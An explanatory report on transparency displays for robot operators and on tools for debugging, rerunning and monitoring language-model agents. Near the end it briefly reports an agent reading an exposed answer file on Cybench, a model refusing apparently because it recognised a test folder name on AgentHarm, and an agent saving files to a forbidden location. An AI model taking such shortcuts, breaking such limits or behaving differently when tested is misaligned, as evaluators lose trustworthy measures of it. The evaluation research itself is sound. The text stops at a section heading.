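The table gives three examples from a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The columns show how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model had been trained on.

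| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early feature responds to a piece of spelling, while the later ones respond to grammatical categories. A share of 0.99 could still come from a tiny effect, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

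The model's accuracy on these grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable. In another model, OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. An accuracy curve would not have shown those later changes, and an explanation that researchers checked at 33 billion tokens might no longer have been correct at the end of training.

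## Robot teammate displays: testing transparency on human operators

Someone supervising a robot has to read its display while doing other work, then decide quickly whether to let it continue. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory ran a series of experiments to test whether a display that explains the robot's behaviour helps people do this. They call a display transparent if it helps the operator understand the agent's intentions, reasoning, performance and future plans.

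### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model that sorts a display's contents into three levels. Situation awareness is noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The examples in the table are for an imaginary supply robot.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
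|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Turning east, away from the bridge |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it has taken into account | The bridge may not hold the load |
| 3 | The results it predicts, and how likely they are | Arrival in 20 minutes with 40% of the battery left |

Levels 1 and 2 are readings of the agent's decisions, and level 3 is a reading of its predictions. Uncertainty is part of level 3 in the model, but some experimenters add it separately to test whether it helps.

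Chen and colleagues suggest that a display doesn't always need all three levels, since an operator in an emergency may need only the proposed action and its likely result. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, points out that nobody had tested this.

Level 2 information can be shown graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for choosing among several vehicles, in which a larger icon means a vehicle can arrive sooner and a fainter one means it is less suited to the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent had passed over the nearest vehicle. Uncertainty is harder to show well. A rise in probability from 95% to 99% looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics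 or ranges over bare probabilities, though they say the research on this is far from clear.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. It chooses its own actions, such as moving on, going round an obstacle or taking cover. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes its display. A map shows the robot's location, and other indicators show its resources and what it has inferred about the soldiers' actions. A panel of icons shows its current plan, the main reason for it (saving time, for example) and the predicted result.

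Red blocks beside the prediction show how much of a resource the robot expects to use, from one block for a little to three for a lot. A solid block followed by a faint one means the robot will use a little and may use a moderate amount. A larger, fainter area around a hazard on the map means its exact position is uncertain.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested an early version on 45 college students in three groups of 15. All three groups saw coloured icons for the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. The second group also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the robot, such as difficult terrain. The third group saw the icons and zones, plus the uncertainty of the zones and the resources the robot expected to have left at the end. The students watched six scenarios and answered questions about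 what the robot was doing.

More information did not clearly improve the operators' awareness. On the four questions that Boyce and colleagues compared across all the groups, the first two groups each averaged 78%, and the third, which had the fullest display, averaged 76%. A combined analysis still found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.014, effect size 0.37), apparently because different displays suited different questions. The first group was best at saying which resources were in good condition, and the second was best at saying which had last dropped, but none of the follow-up comparisons on single questions was significant.

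The students also had to say why a resource had dropped. The first group scored 31% on this question, while the other two groups scored 86% and 79%. The first group's display did not contain the answer, so Boyce and colleagues left the question out of the comparison.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which each participant used four displays in varying order while watching for threats. The displays showed level 1 only, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three with uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with all three levels than with levels 1 and 2, and predicted its future state better with all three than with either of the simpler displays. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores (η² =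 0.061 and 0.066). Adding uncertainty brought no further gain.

The improvement in prediction is partly expected, because only the fuller displays showed the robot's own predictions. The improvement in understanding is more interesting, because both displays in that comparison showed the robot's reasons. But Bhaskara reports no other significant differences in understanding between the four displays, so even the fullest ones did not clearly improve understanding over the simplest.

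Both experiments also measured trust. In the study by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust was highest with all three levels (η² = 0.097) and slightly, but not significantly, lower when the display added uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues gave students the same trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group that saw the zones and fell slightly in the other two. These changes differed significantly between groups (p = 0.045, η² = 0.137), but a second questionnaire, about trust in robots, showed no such pattern.

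### Telling better judgement from greater trust

Chen and colleagues want transparency to produce calibrated trust, which leads people to follow good advice and reject bad advice. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable agent should make people trust it less. To measure calibration, an experiment has to include some wrong advice and count how often people follow and reject each kind.

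| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The operator rejects it | Needless rejection | Correct rejection |

Suppose an agent makes 30 suggestions, 20 right and 10 wrong. An operator uses a plain display, then one that makes the agent look impressive, then one that explains the agent's reasons.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
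|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Impressive | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 28 | 20 |
| Explanatory | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 20 | 26 |

The impressive display only makes the operator more willing to accept suggestions and does not increase the total number of correct decisions. Correct acceptances rise from 75% to 95%, so the display would look successful if rejections were not counted. With the explanatory display, the operator accepts as many suggestions as with the plain one, but more of those suggestions are correct.

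The total number of correct decisions can be misleading too. Someone who accepted all 30 suggestions without reading them would also get 20 right, and if the agent were right 95% of the time, they would score 95%. Averaging the two rates avoids this problem, because accepting every suggestion always scores 50%. The average is 62.5% for the plain display, 52.5% for the impressive one and 85% for the explanatory one.

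### IMPACT: choosing between two plans

IMPACT was a US defence project on managing groups of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students act as operators with a simulated version of IMPACT's planning agent. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan, and the student could accept it or choose an alternative. The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one also explained how factors such as speed and sensor coverage had affected the recommendation, and the fullest added projections and their uncertainty, for instance that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

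Bhaskara gives the rates for the fuller displays and the differences between them, from which the rates for the basic display follow.

| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Both rates rose, so the students were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Showing the agent's reasons helped with both kinds of decision. Adding information about uncertainty hardly changed the acceptances but significantly increased the correct rejections, perhaps because students could see what to question. Students also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. This is the strongest result in favour of transparency in the series, since trust and judgement improved together.

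The fullest display added both projections and uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, performance was again best when the display included everything. But Bhaskara notes that the follow-up's report omitted the statistics for correct acceptances, and that students rated the display with uncertainty the least usable.

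The supporting information in the study by Mercado and colleagues was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Real agents may not always provide accurate information. If an agent is overconfident, like those that Kaddour and colleagues tested, a level 3 display of its forecasts could make an operator's decisions worse. The IMPACT experiments did not test this.

### RoboLeader: when more explanation brought errors back

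RoboLeader is a software agent that recommends routes for a convoy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested it with 60 people with an average age of 21. Each participant guided three vehicles through a simulated town on three missions, while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Map icons and messages from a commander gave participants enough information to spot the mistakes.

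One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw both, plus how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. The table shows average numbers of correct decisions, calculated from the average numbers of errors. Scores on the trust questionnaire range from 12 to 84.

| Display | Correct acceptances (of 12) | Correct rejections (of 6) | Trust |
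|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 11.2 (93%) | 2.8 (46%) | 58.6 |
| With the reason | 10.9 (91%) | 4.9 (81%) | 54.4 |
| With the reason and the report's age | 11.3 (94%) | 3.4 (56%) | 61.6 |

When the display showed only a recommendation, people accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, and six of the 20 participants accepted all of them. Adding the reason for the recommendation greatly reduced this overreliance (p = 0.001, effect size r = 0.55), but much of it returned when the display also showed the age of the report (p = 0.016, r = 0.43). How often people accepted correct suggestions hardly changed.

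The group with the best judgement reported the least trust. Its trust was significantly lower than that of the group that saw the report's age, but the difference from the recommendation-only group could be due to chance. A designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have chosen the display with the report's age, and operators would have accepted almost half of the bad advice.

Wright and colleagues added the age of the report to make people think about the quality of the information. They suggest that it had the opposite effect because it was ambiguous. An operator who reads that a report of fog is four hours old still has to guess whether the fog has cleared, and may leave the decision to the agent. This is plausible, but the third group received information that was both more extensive and more ambiguous, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. That group also reported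 less frustration than the group given the reason alone, and answered questions about its surroundings better. Wright and colleagues think its members may have neglected the route decisions in favour of other tasks.

Participants who wrongly accepted a detour were not necessarily careless. Their only information about the alternative route came from the instructions, which described it as at least as safe as the original, so accepting it may have seemed a sensible precaution. The simulation also paused while they made each decision, which a real convoy would not do.

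In a second experiment with 60 other people, the map showed possible hazards on both routes, so RoboLeader gave longer explanations that described how it had weighed each hazard. This time the displays did not significantly affect overreliance. On average, people wrongly accepted 1.0 of the six bad suggestions with the recommendation alone, 0.9 with reasons, and 1.5 with reasons and the age of the reports.

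Wrong acceptances changed most between the experiments in the group that saw no reasons, falling from 3.25 to 1.0. The fuller map produced most of the reduction that explanations had produced in the first experiment. In her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that people with the fuller map rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations whichever display they used, so part of the improvement may come from greater scepticism. Still, the comparison suggests that independent information about the world can protect operators from bad advice at least as well as an account of the agent's reasoning.

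### Mixed results on trust and uncertainty

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including the IMPACT experiments, the four-display test of the Autonomous Squad Member and Wright's convoy experiments. Chen co-wrote at least four of the five, so the review shows how consistent one research programme's results were, but not whether other laboratories could reproduce them.

Showing reasons generally improved performance, but adding more information did not reliably help. In another of Wright's experiments, for example, people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the display gave reasons than when it gave only basic information, but adding predictions to the reasons increased fuel use. Battery use did not show these differences.

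Results on trust were inconsistent. Trust rose with the fullest display in the first IMPACT study, levelled off once the Autonomous Squad Member's display included uncertainty, and dipped when RoboLeader gave its reasons. Usability ratings were similarly inconsistent. Bhaskara suggests that differences between the interfaces may explain this. The meaning of "high transparency" also varied, as a display with that label might add uncertainty in one study, predicted outcomes in another and the age of a report in a third.

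By Bhaskara's account, only one of the five studies had measured situation awareness, although better awareness was supposed to explain why transparency worked. The full report by Wright and colleagues does include awareness scores for the first convoy experiment, but they don't support that explanation. People who saw RoboLeader's reasons made better decisions than people who saw only the recommendation, but did not score significantly higher on awareness. Scores for predicting the convoy's future rose steadily as the display showed more information, even though decisions got worse when it added the age of the report. General awareness of a situation may not help an operator make a particular decision.

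### Workload and reading time

A fuller display gives people more to read, so Chen and colleagues expected it to increase workload, but questionnaires mostly showed no increase. In Boyce and colleagues' study, average workload was 38, 37 and 41 out of 100 for the three displays, with no significant differences. The first convoy experiment, both IMPACT studies and the four-display test also showed no significant increase. Wright and colleagues checked the convoy result by tracking participants' eyes, since pupils tend to widen under mental effort, and again found no clear difference. But they had complete eye data for only 12 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

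The results for time were less consistent. Fuller displays did not slow decisions in the first IMPACT study or the first convoy experiment. In the follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, people took significantly longer as the display added information, and in the soldier-team experiment they spent longer at each checkpoint when they could see the robot's reasons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also cites a study by Helldin and colleagues on target-classification software. Showing the accuracy and uncertainty of its sensors helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

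Slower decisions are worthwhile if they are better and the operator has time to make them. Developers who can pause and rerun an agent usually have that time, but someone supervising a moving vehicle may not.

### Who benefits from an explanation

The same display can help one operator and hinder another. In the first convoy experiment, people who did well on a test of mentally rotating objects were much better than the others at choosing routes when they saw RoboLeader's reasons. The two groups did about equally well with the other displays. In the second experiment, a questionnaire measured people's complacency, meaning their tendency to rely on automation uncritically. Complacency made no difference to overreliance when people saw no reasons, but when they did, the less complacent people did better than the more complacent ones, mainly because the explanations seemed to harm the complacent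 group.

This gives some support to Sundar's 2026 proposal that users should choose which explanations to see and when. But people may not choose the displays that help them most. In the first convoy experiment, participants rated the display that led to the best decisions as the least usable.

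## AGDebugger and AgentStepper: pausing and rerunning language-model agents

AGDebugger and AgentStepper are debuggers that let a developer pause a language-model agent, change an instruction or a tool's output, and see what the agent does next. The robot displays in the Army experiments showed operators the agent's reasons, but operators could not check whether the agent would have decided differently without those reasons. Rerunning a decision makes that check possible, and the idea is decades older than language-model agents.

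### Debrief: replaying a pilot's decision

Debrief was a 1994 program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. Johnson, in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes how a user could read a summary of a finished mission, click on a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask for the reason. Debrief then:

1. rebuilt the situation from the changes it had recorded at each decision
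2. ran the pilot's decision program again, without any connection to the flight simulator, to confirm that it made the same choice
3. removed one fact from the situation and ran the program again
4. counted that fact as a reason if the choice changed, then tested the next one.

Debrief needed seven of these altered runs to explain the weapons decision. It used two to establish that the approaching aircraft mattered, and five to find which facts about it mattered, such as that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in a slightly different situation. It could explain the decision without mentioning any of the more than 6,000 rules that fired in a typical mission.

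US Naval Reserve pilots found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, though Johnson gives no figures. The method could miss a reason that was the absence of something, unless the program explicitly recorded that absence. Removing one fact at a time also fails when either of two facts would have been enough for the decision, because removing only one doesn't change it.

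Debrief's method assumes that the pilot makes the same choice whenever the situation is the same. A language model may choose differently in the same situation because its output can vary by chance. Its situation may also include web pages and files that are hard to restore.

### What a trace contains

A coding agent's trace of prompts, responses, tool calls and outputs can be very long. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent.

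Agents in a team also send each other messages, each with a sender, a recipient and text. AGDebugger's designers worked with Magentic-One, a team in which an Orchestrator plans the work and four other agents browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The trace can also include internal "thoughts", which the software logs but does not send to the other agents. Magentic-One's agents exchanged 71 messages before wrongly answering a short question about baseball, and 90 before wrongly answering one about the birthplaces of US presidents.

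### AGDebugger: returning to an earlier message

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built teams of AI agents. The developers had to read long conversations in a single text file. They could not stop a run that was going wrong and retry it from the last good point. After changing a prompt or a tool, they had to restart the whole task, often several times, because the same error did not always recur.

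AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before the team processes each message. For the Web Surfer, a web-browsing agent, this state includes the address of the current page and the position on it. To test an idea, the developer edits an old message. AGDebugger then restores the state saved before that message, delivers the edited version and lets the team continue. The original run stays intact, and the new one appears beside it as a branch, so the developer can compare them.

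The restored state is only approximate. AGDebugger does not save the scripts running inside a web page or anything on the website's server, and it can't take back an email an agent has sent. Epperson and colleagues decided this was good enough, since the agents observe their environment again before they continue.

The study had two parts and 14 participants. In the first part, six people each examined two failed runs for 15 minutes, one with the full AGDebugger and one with a version that had no overview and could not reset messages. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before editing anything. Five of the six preferred the full version, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both.

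In the second part, eight other people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. Only two succeeded. They made 24 edits as a group, of which 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified one and five changed the plan. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, so they found it useful for exploring a failure, even though most did not repair it.

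Some edits failed because participants didn't know enough about how the agents worked. For example, the Web Surfer handles one task per instruction, but some people asked it to visit three websites. Nobody changed an agent's standing prompt or its model, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

Participants also found it hard to tell whether their edits had any effect. A late edit is a small part of a long conversation, and the model may give more weight to the earlier messages. One participant eventually wrote instructions in capital letters. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning.

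### A failure from first wrong step to rerun

The baseball question asked how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The correct answer is 519. The failure and one way of repairing it went roughly as follows:

1. The Web Surfer reached a page with the right table of statistics.
2. The Orchestrator told it to identify the player with the most walks and give his at bats, without telling it to sort the table. This is a plausible first wrong step.
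3. The Web Surfer misread the table, and the agents tended to give the figure for a more famous player.
4. A participant returned to the Orchestrator's message and told the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and report the at bats in the first row.
5. AGDebugger restored the earlier state, and the team continued with the new instruction.

One of the two successful participants got the right answer by telling the agents to sort the table first. The other, apparently working on the same question, told the agents to look for the answer with code instead of searching the web. If two different edits can repair a run, neither identifies the only cause of the failure, so the vague instruction may not have been the only problem. The Web Surfer's difficulty with tables may be the more important fault, and a developer who only improved the instruction would not fix it.

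Unlike reading the trace, rerunning the agents tests what they do, so the result doesn't depend on whether their reasoning text is faithful.

### AgentStepper: pausing a coding agent

AgentStepper is for agents that write and repair software. It shows two conversations side by side, one between the agent's program and the language model, and one between the program and its tools. Another language model summarises each event in a sentence, and the developer can open the full text.

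The developer can set breakpoints, like those in ordinary debuggers, to pause the agent before and after every model query and tool call. During a pause, the developer can rewrite the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or the tool's output, then let the agent continue to the next breakpoint or run freely. For instance, to see how the agent would handle an error it has not yet met, the developer can replace a tool's output with an error message.

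AgentStepper saves a version of the code after every tool call and shows the differences in a third panel. Coding agents usually work on a private copy and hand over their changes only if they consider the run successful, so the user of a failed run may otherwise receive nothing.

To connect an agent, a developer inserts calls to AgentStepper around the agent's model queries and tool calls. Hutter and Pradel changed 42 lines in SWE-Agent, which resolves reported software problems. They changed 39 lines each in RepairAgent, which fixes bugs, and ExecutionAgent, which sets up projects and runs their tests. These line counts don't measure the time it took to understand each agent's code.

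Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in a test of AgentStepper. Half used AgentStepper and half read the raw logs in a code editor. Everyone answered questions about one run and looked for the bugs that had made two other agents fail.

| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
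| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents, which left the AgentStepper group with only ten attempts at the bugs. They report that AgentStepper had a statistically significant advantage in finding bugs, but the sample is very small. For each bug, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five with AgentStepper. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.24 for each bug and 0.07 for the two combined.

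In one of the bugs, RepairAgent's editing tool reported success, but a fault in the agent's program kept the change from reaching the code. A developer could miss this when reading the log, which contained the success message, but could see in AgentStepper's code panel that the code had not changed.

All the participants examined runs that had already finished, so the study gives some support to the summaries and the code panel but does not test breakpoints or live editing.

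### Why one successful rerun proves little

Suppose an agent has failed a task but would succeed in 20% of reruns with no changes. A useless edit then has a 20% chance of appearing to work. A developer who tries five useless edits, running each once, has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of seeing at least one success. Some participants in the AGDebugger study made five edits. Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that a good outcome after an edit may be luck, and they recommend running the same edit several times.

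Repeated runs of the edited version are not enough on their own, because the developer also needs to know how often the agent would have recovered anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore restore the situation before the suspect step and continue from it five times with the new action and five times with the agent's original one. They score the edit by the difference:

effect of the edit = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

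If the new action leads to success in four runs of five and the original in one of five, the effect is 60 percentage points. For a single failure, this is still weak evidence that the edit helped. If the edit made no difference and five of the ten runs succeeded, chance alone would put at least four of those successes in the edited runs about 10% of the time. Averages over many failures are more reliable. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures, chosen because the agents rarely recovered from them unaided (3.5% of the time on average). When 13 language models each proposed one corrected action per failure, the best model averaged an effect of 51.3 points.

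They also point out that a repair can work without correcting the earliest cause. If an agent misreads a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step might let it succeed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents similar software, which has the agent choose again at a given step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The tests so far use only synthetic cases.

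A fair comparison also depends on restoring the original situation accurately. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script in place of a language model. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

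The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed all the differences. The copies had always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the fault. The fault did not change whether the script completed its tasks, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such faults affect language-model agents.

### InconLens: comparing runs of the same task

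When some runs of a task succeed and others fail, the differences between them suggest what to test. These differences are hard to find by reading, because two runs may use different agents and tools to reach the same point. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up the runs by milestones, such as finding a share price or generating a script.

The software looks for milestones in the Orchestrator's messages. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and marks a possible boundary where two neighbouring messages differ sharply. A language model then describes the segments, and the developer merges, splits or corrects the proposed milestones. A flow diagram shows how many runs took each path between milestones. Paths are green if they succeeded, red if they failed, and orange if they failed at first but later recovered. Clicking a path shows each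 run's actions side by side, and the developer can then open the original log.

In a case study, a developer who had helped design InconLens compared five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. All five failed, but at different points. Some runs kept searching websites for market prices until a test meant to block bots stopped them. Others switched to writing scripts that fetched the data, and got further. The developer suggested detecting repeated, fruitless web visits and changing strategy sooner.

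This explanation is promising, but the comparison does not prove it, because the runs that switched to scripts may have differed in other ways. A developer could test it by returning to a stuck run and comparing several reruns with and without an instruction to use a script.

Five other experts used InconLens on the same case and reported that it saved time and effort. The study did not compare InconLens with another tool or measure whether the experts' diagnoses were correct. InconLens also uses a language model to determine whether each run reached each milestone, and the model can be wrong. The tool suits a few runs of one task, but searching thousands of runs requires more automation.

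### DoVer: testing suspected causes automatically

*DoVer* (short for "do-then-verify"; Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the kind of experiment that people ran by hand in AGDebugger. It adapts AGDebugger so that a language model can propose a cause, edit a message and restart the agents.

DoVer divides a failed run into trials, each beginning when the agents make a new plan. For each trial, it identifies a suspect step and rewrites either the plan or the Orchestrator's instruction. It then restores the state before that step and runs the edited version three times. If at least two runs succeed, DoVer confirms the suspected cause. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs, it rejects the cause when they made little progress and counts it as partly confirmed when they got clearly closer to the answer. Other results are inconclusive, often because the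 agents did not follow the edit.

The table shows results for Magentic-One, running on the older model GPT-4o, on web-research tasks from the AssistantBench and GAIA collections. The percentages under each verdict are shares of the edited trials.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Success rate after editing | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Rejected | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
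| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On mathematics problems with a different team of agents, the success rate was 49%.

In one confirmed case, the Web Surfer had scrolled aimlessly through NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. DoVer told it to search only the relevant week and look for certain keywords, and the team found the right answer. In a rejected case, DoVer's hypothesis was that the Web Surfer could not find a data file, so DoVer told it to open the file. The Web Surfer had already opened it, and opening it again did not help.

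Many results were inconclusive because the agents lacked abilities they needed, which a clearer instruction alone could not fix. For example, DoVer told the Web Surfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but it could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

Ma and colleagues also explain why looking for a single first wrong step often fails. They reviewed 29 failed GAIA runs in which human annotators had marked one decisive error, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible errors. In others, both the Orchestrator and another agent had made mistakes. In the NASA example, the Orchestrator later told the Web Surfer to click a button that did not exist, and the Web Surfer clicked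 an unrelated one.

The success rates of 18–28% are encouraging, but they do not measure how often DoVer found the true cause. Ma and colleagues report no reruns with the original messages, so some successes may be chance recoveries. They tried two methods that asked a model to criticise and revise the final answer, and neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs in the mixed-level set. This makes it less likely that just any second attempt would have worked, but unedited reruns from the same step are still needed to check. The model that writes the edits also sees the correct answer, which could help it steer the agents towards success without finding the original error. Developers rarely have the correct answer to a new task from a user, though they often have it for test tasks.

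Restoring an agent's state also takes more work than pausing it. Adding the ability to restore state to the second team took about a thousand lines of code and a few days, even though the team's mathematics problems involved no websites or other outside systems.

### AgentGUI: supervising long runs

Debuggers like these are mostly for investigating failures, but agents that work for hours may need correction before they finish. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for watching and redirecting several agents at once. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows a feed of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, its commands and files, a timeline of how long each activity took, and a detailed log. The user can interrupt the agent with a message, rewrite its task, or hand the task to a different model.

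Eight people used both AgentGUI and the standard dashboard for the same agent to answer questions about finished runs. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of that difference.

AgentGUI can also use a language model as a manager. The manager breaks the task into criteria, checks them against the trace and the files, and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back with comments. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four small models, which had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. Each model attempted the task 50 times.

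| Size of model (parameters) | Files completed before the check | After one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model improved most, probably because it had tried to save some files in a forbidden location and the manager noticed they were missing. The score measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. No group of agents got a second turn without the manager's comments, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can steer agents successfully during a live run.

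## Docent: analysing large collections of agent runs

Docent uses language models to search, summarise and compare the traces of many agent runs. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released it in March 2025. AGDebugger and AgentStepper let a developer edit and rerun a trace, but the developer first has to know which trace to open.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Introducing Docent* that a benchmark of 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens of output. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 hours to read a single run of 300,000 tokens.

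A small sample is likely to miss rare problems. If 1% of runs contain a certain fault, a developer who reads 20 runs chosen at random has an 82% chance of missing it. A developer who does find an example still won't know how common the fault is.

### Summaries, searches and judges

Docent stores each run with details such as the model's name, the task and the score. An ordinary database query can answer questions that need only these details, such as which model has the highest average score. If a question requires reading the transcripts, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task, Docent has a language model read them and look for examples.

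Docent then sorts the matches into clusters. It writes a short description of how each transcript matches the question. A large language model proposes categories for these descriptions, and a smaller, cheaper model assigns each description to a category.

To measure how common a behaviour is, users can set up a judge, a language model that applies written criteria, called a rubric, to one run at a time. Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges* recommends writing the rubric as a step-by-step procedure. The judge returns a label, such as "match" or "no match", and an explanation with links to passages in the transcript.

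Good criteria are hard to write. Reading the tests before writing the code, for example, is cheating on some benchmarks and normal practice on others. Transluce warns that judges take rubrics literally and apply them inconsistently. Docent can therefore draft a rubric from a sample of transcripts, ask the user about borderline cases and revise the wording.

All these readings are reconstructions, so they can be wrong even when the log is complete. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

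### InterCode: an agent without its tools

InterCode is a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to recover a hidden piece of text. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, five times on each of 79 tasks, and it succeeded in 68.6% of the runs. They used Docent to find out why the other runs had failed:

1. They asked Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, and saw that many runs involved missing software.
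2. They asked which tools the agent had tried to use but could not find.
3. They installed 14 packages, including programs for reading image metadata and analysing network traffic, and gave the agent internet access.
4. They ran the tasks again, and the solve rate rose to 78%.

The improvement amounts to about 37 of the 395 runs, or 30% of the original failures. In their introduction, Meng and colleagues attribute it to the packages, but they changed the internet access at the same time, and at least one task depended on that access. The experiment shows that the test environment was limiting the agent's performance, but not how much each change contributed to the improvement.

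The agent still failed 11 tasks in all five runs. The researchers examined these by hand and concluded that four were broken. In one, the recorded answer was wrong. Two required images the agent had no way to view, and one asked for the owner of an internet address that had since changed hands. Without those four tasks, the solve rate would be about 82%.

The agent solved five of the other seven after the researchers gave it hints or edited its code. In one case, they only had to point it to a file named "hidden", which it had found but not opened. In another, they searched the web, worked out where on the disk the answer was likely to be, and told the agent to look there. The agent seems to have been close to succeeding alone in the first case, but its success in the second is much weaker evidence of its ability.

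Faulty tests can also make an agent look better than it is. On Cybench, a harder set of security exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12 of 40 tasks at least once. A search for "unintended shortcuts" found that the agent had read the answer to one of these tasks in a setup file that had been left exposed. After Meng and colleagues removed the answer, the agent failed the task ten times in a row.

A third benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. An error message in it included a folder name containing "harmful_tools", and after seeing it, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story. When the researchers removed those words from the message, Claude no longer refused. Claude may therefore have refused more because it recognised the test than because it is generally unwilling to plagiarise.

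### Terminal-Bench: a newer model that ran out of time

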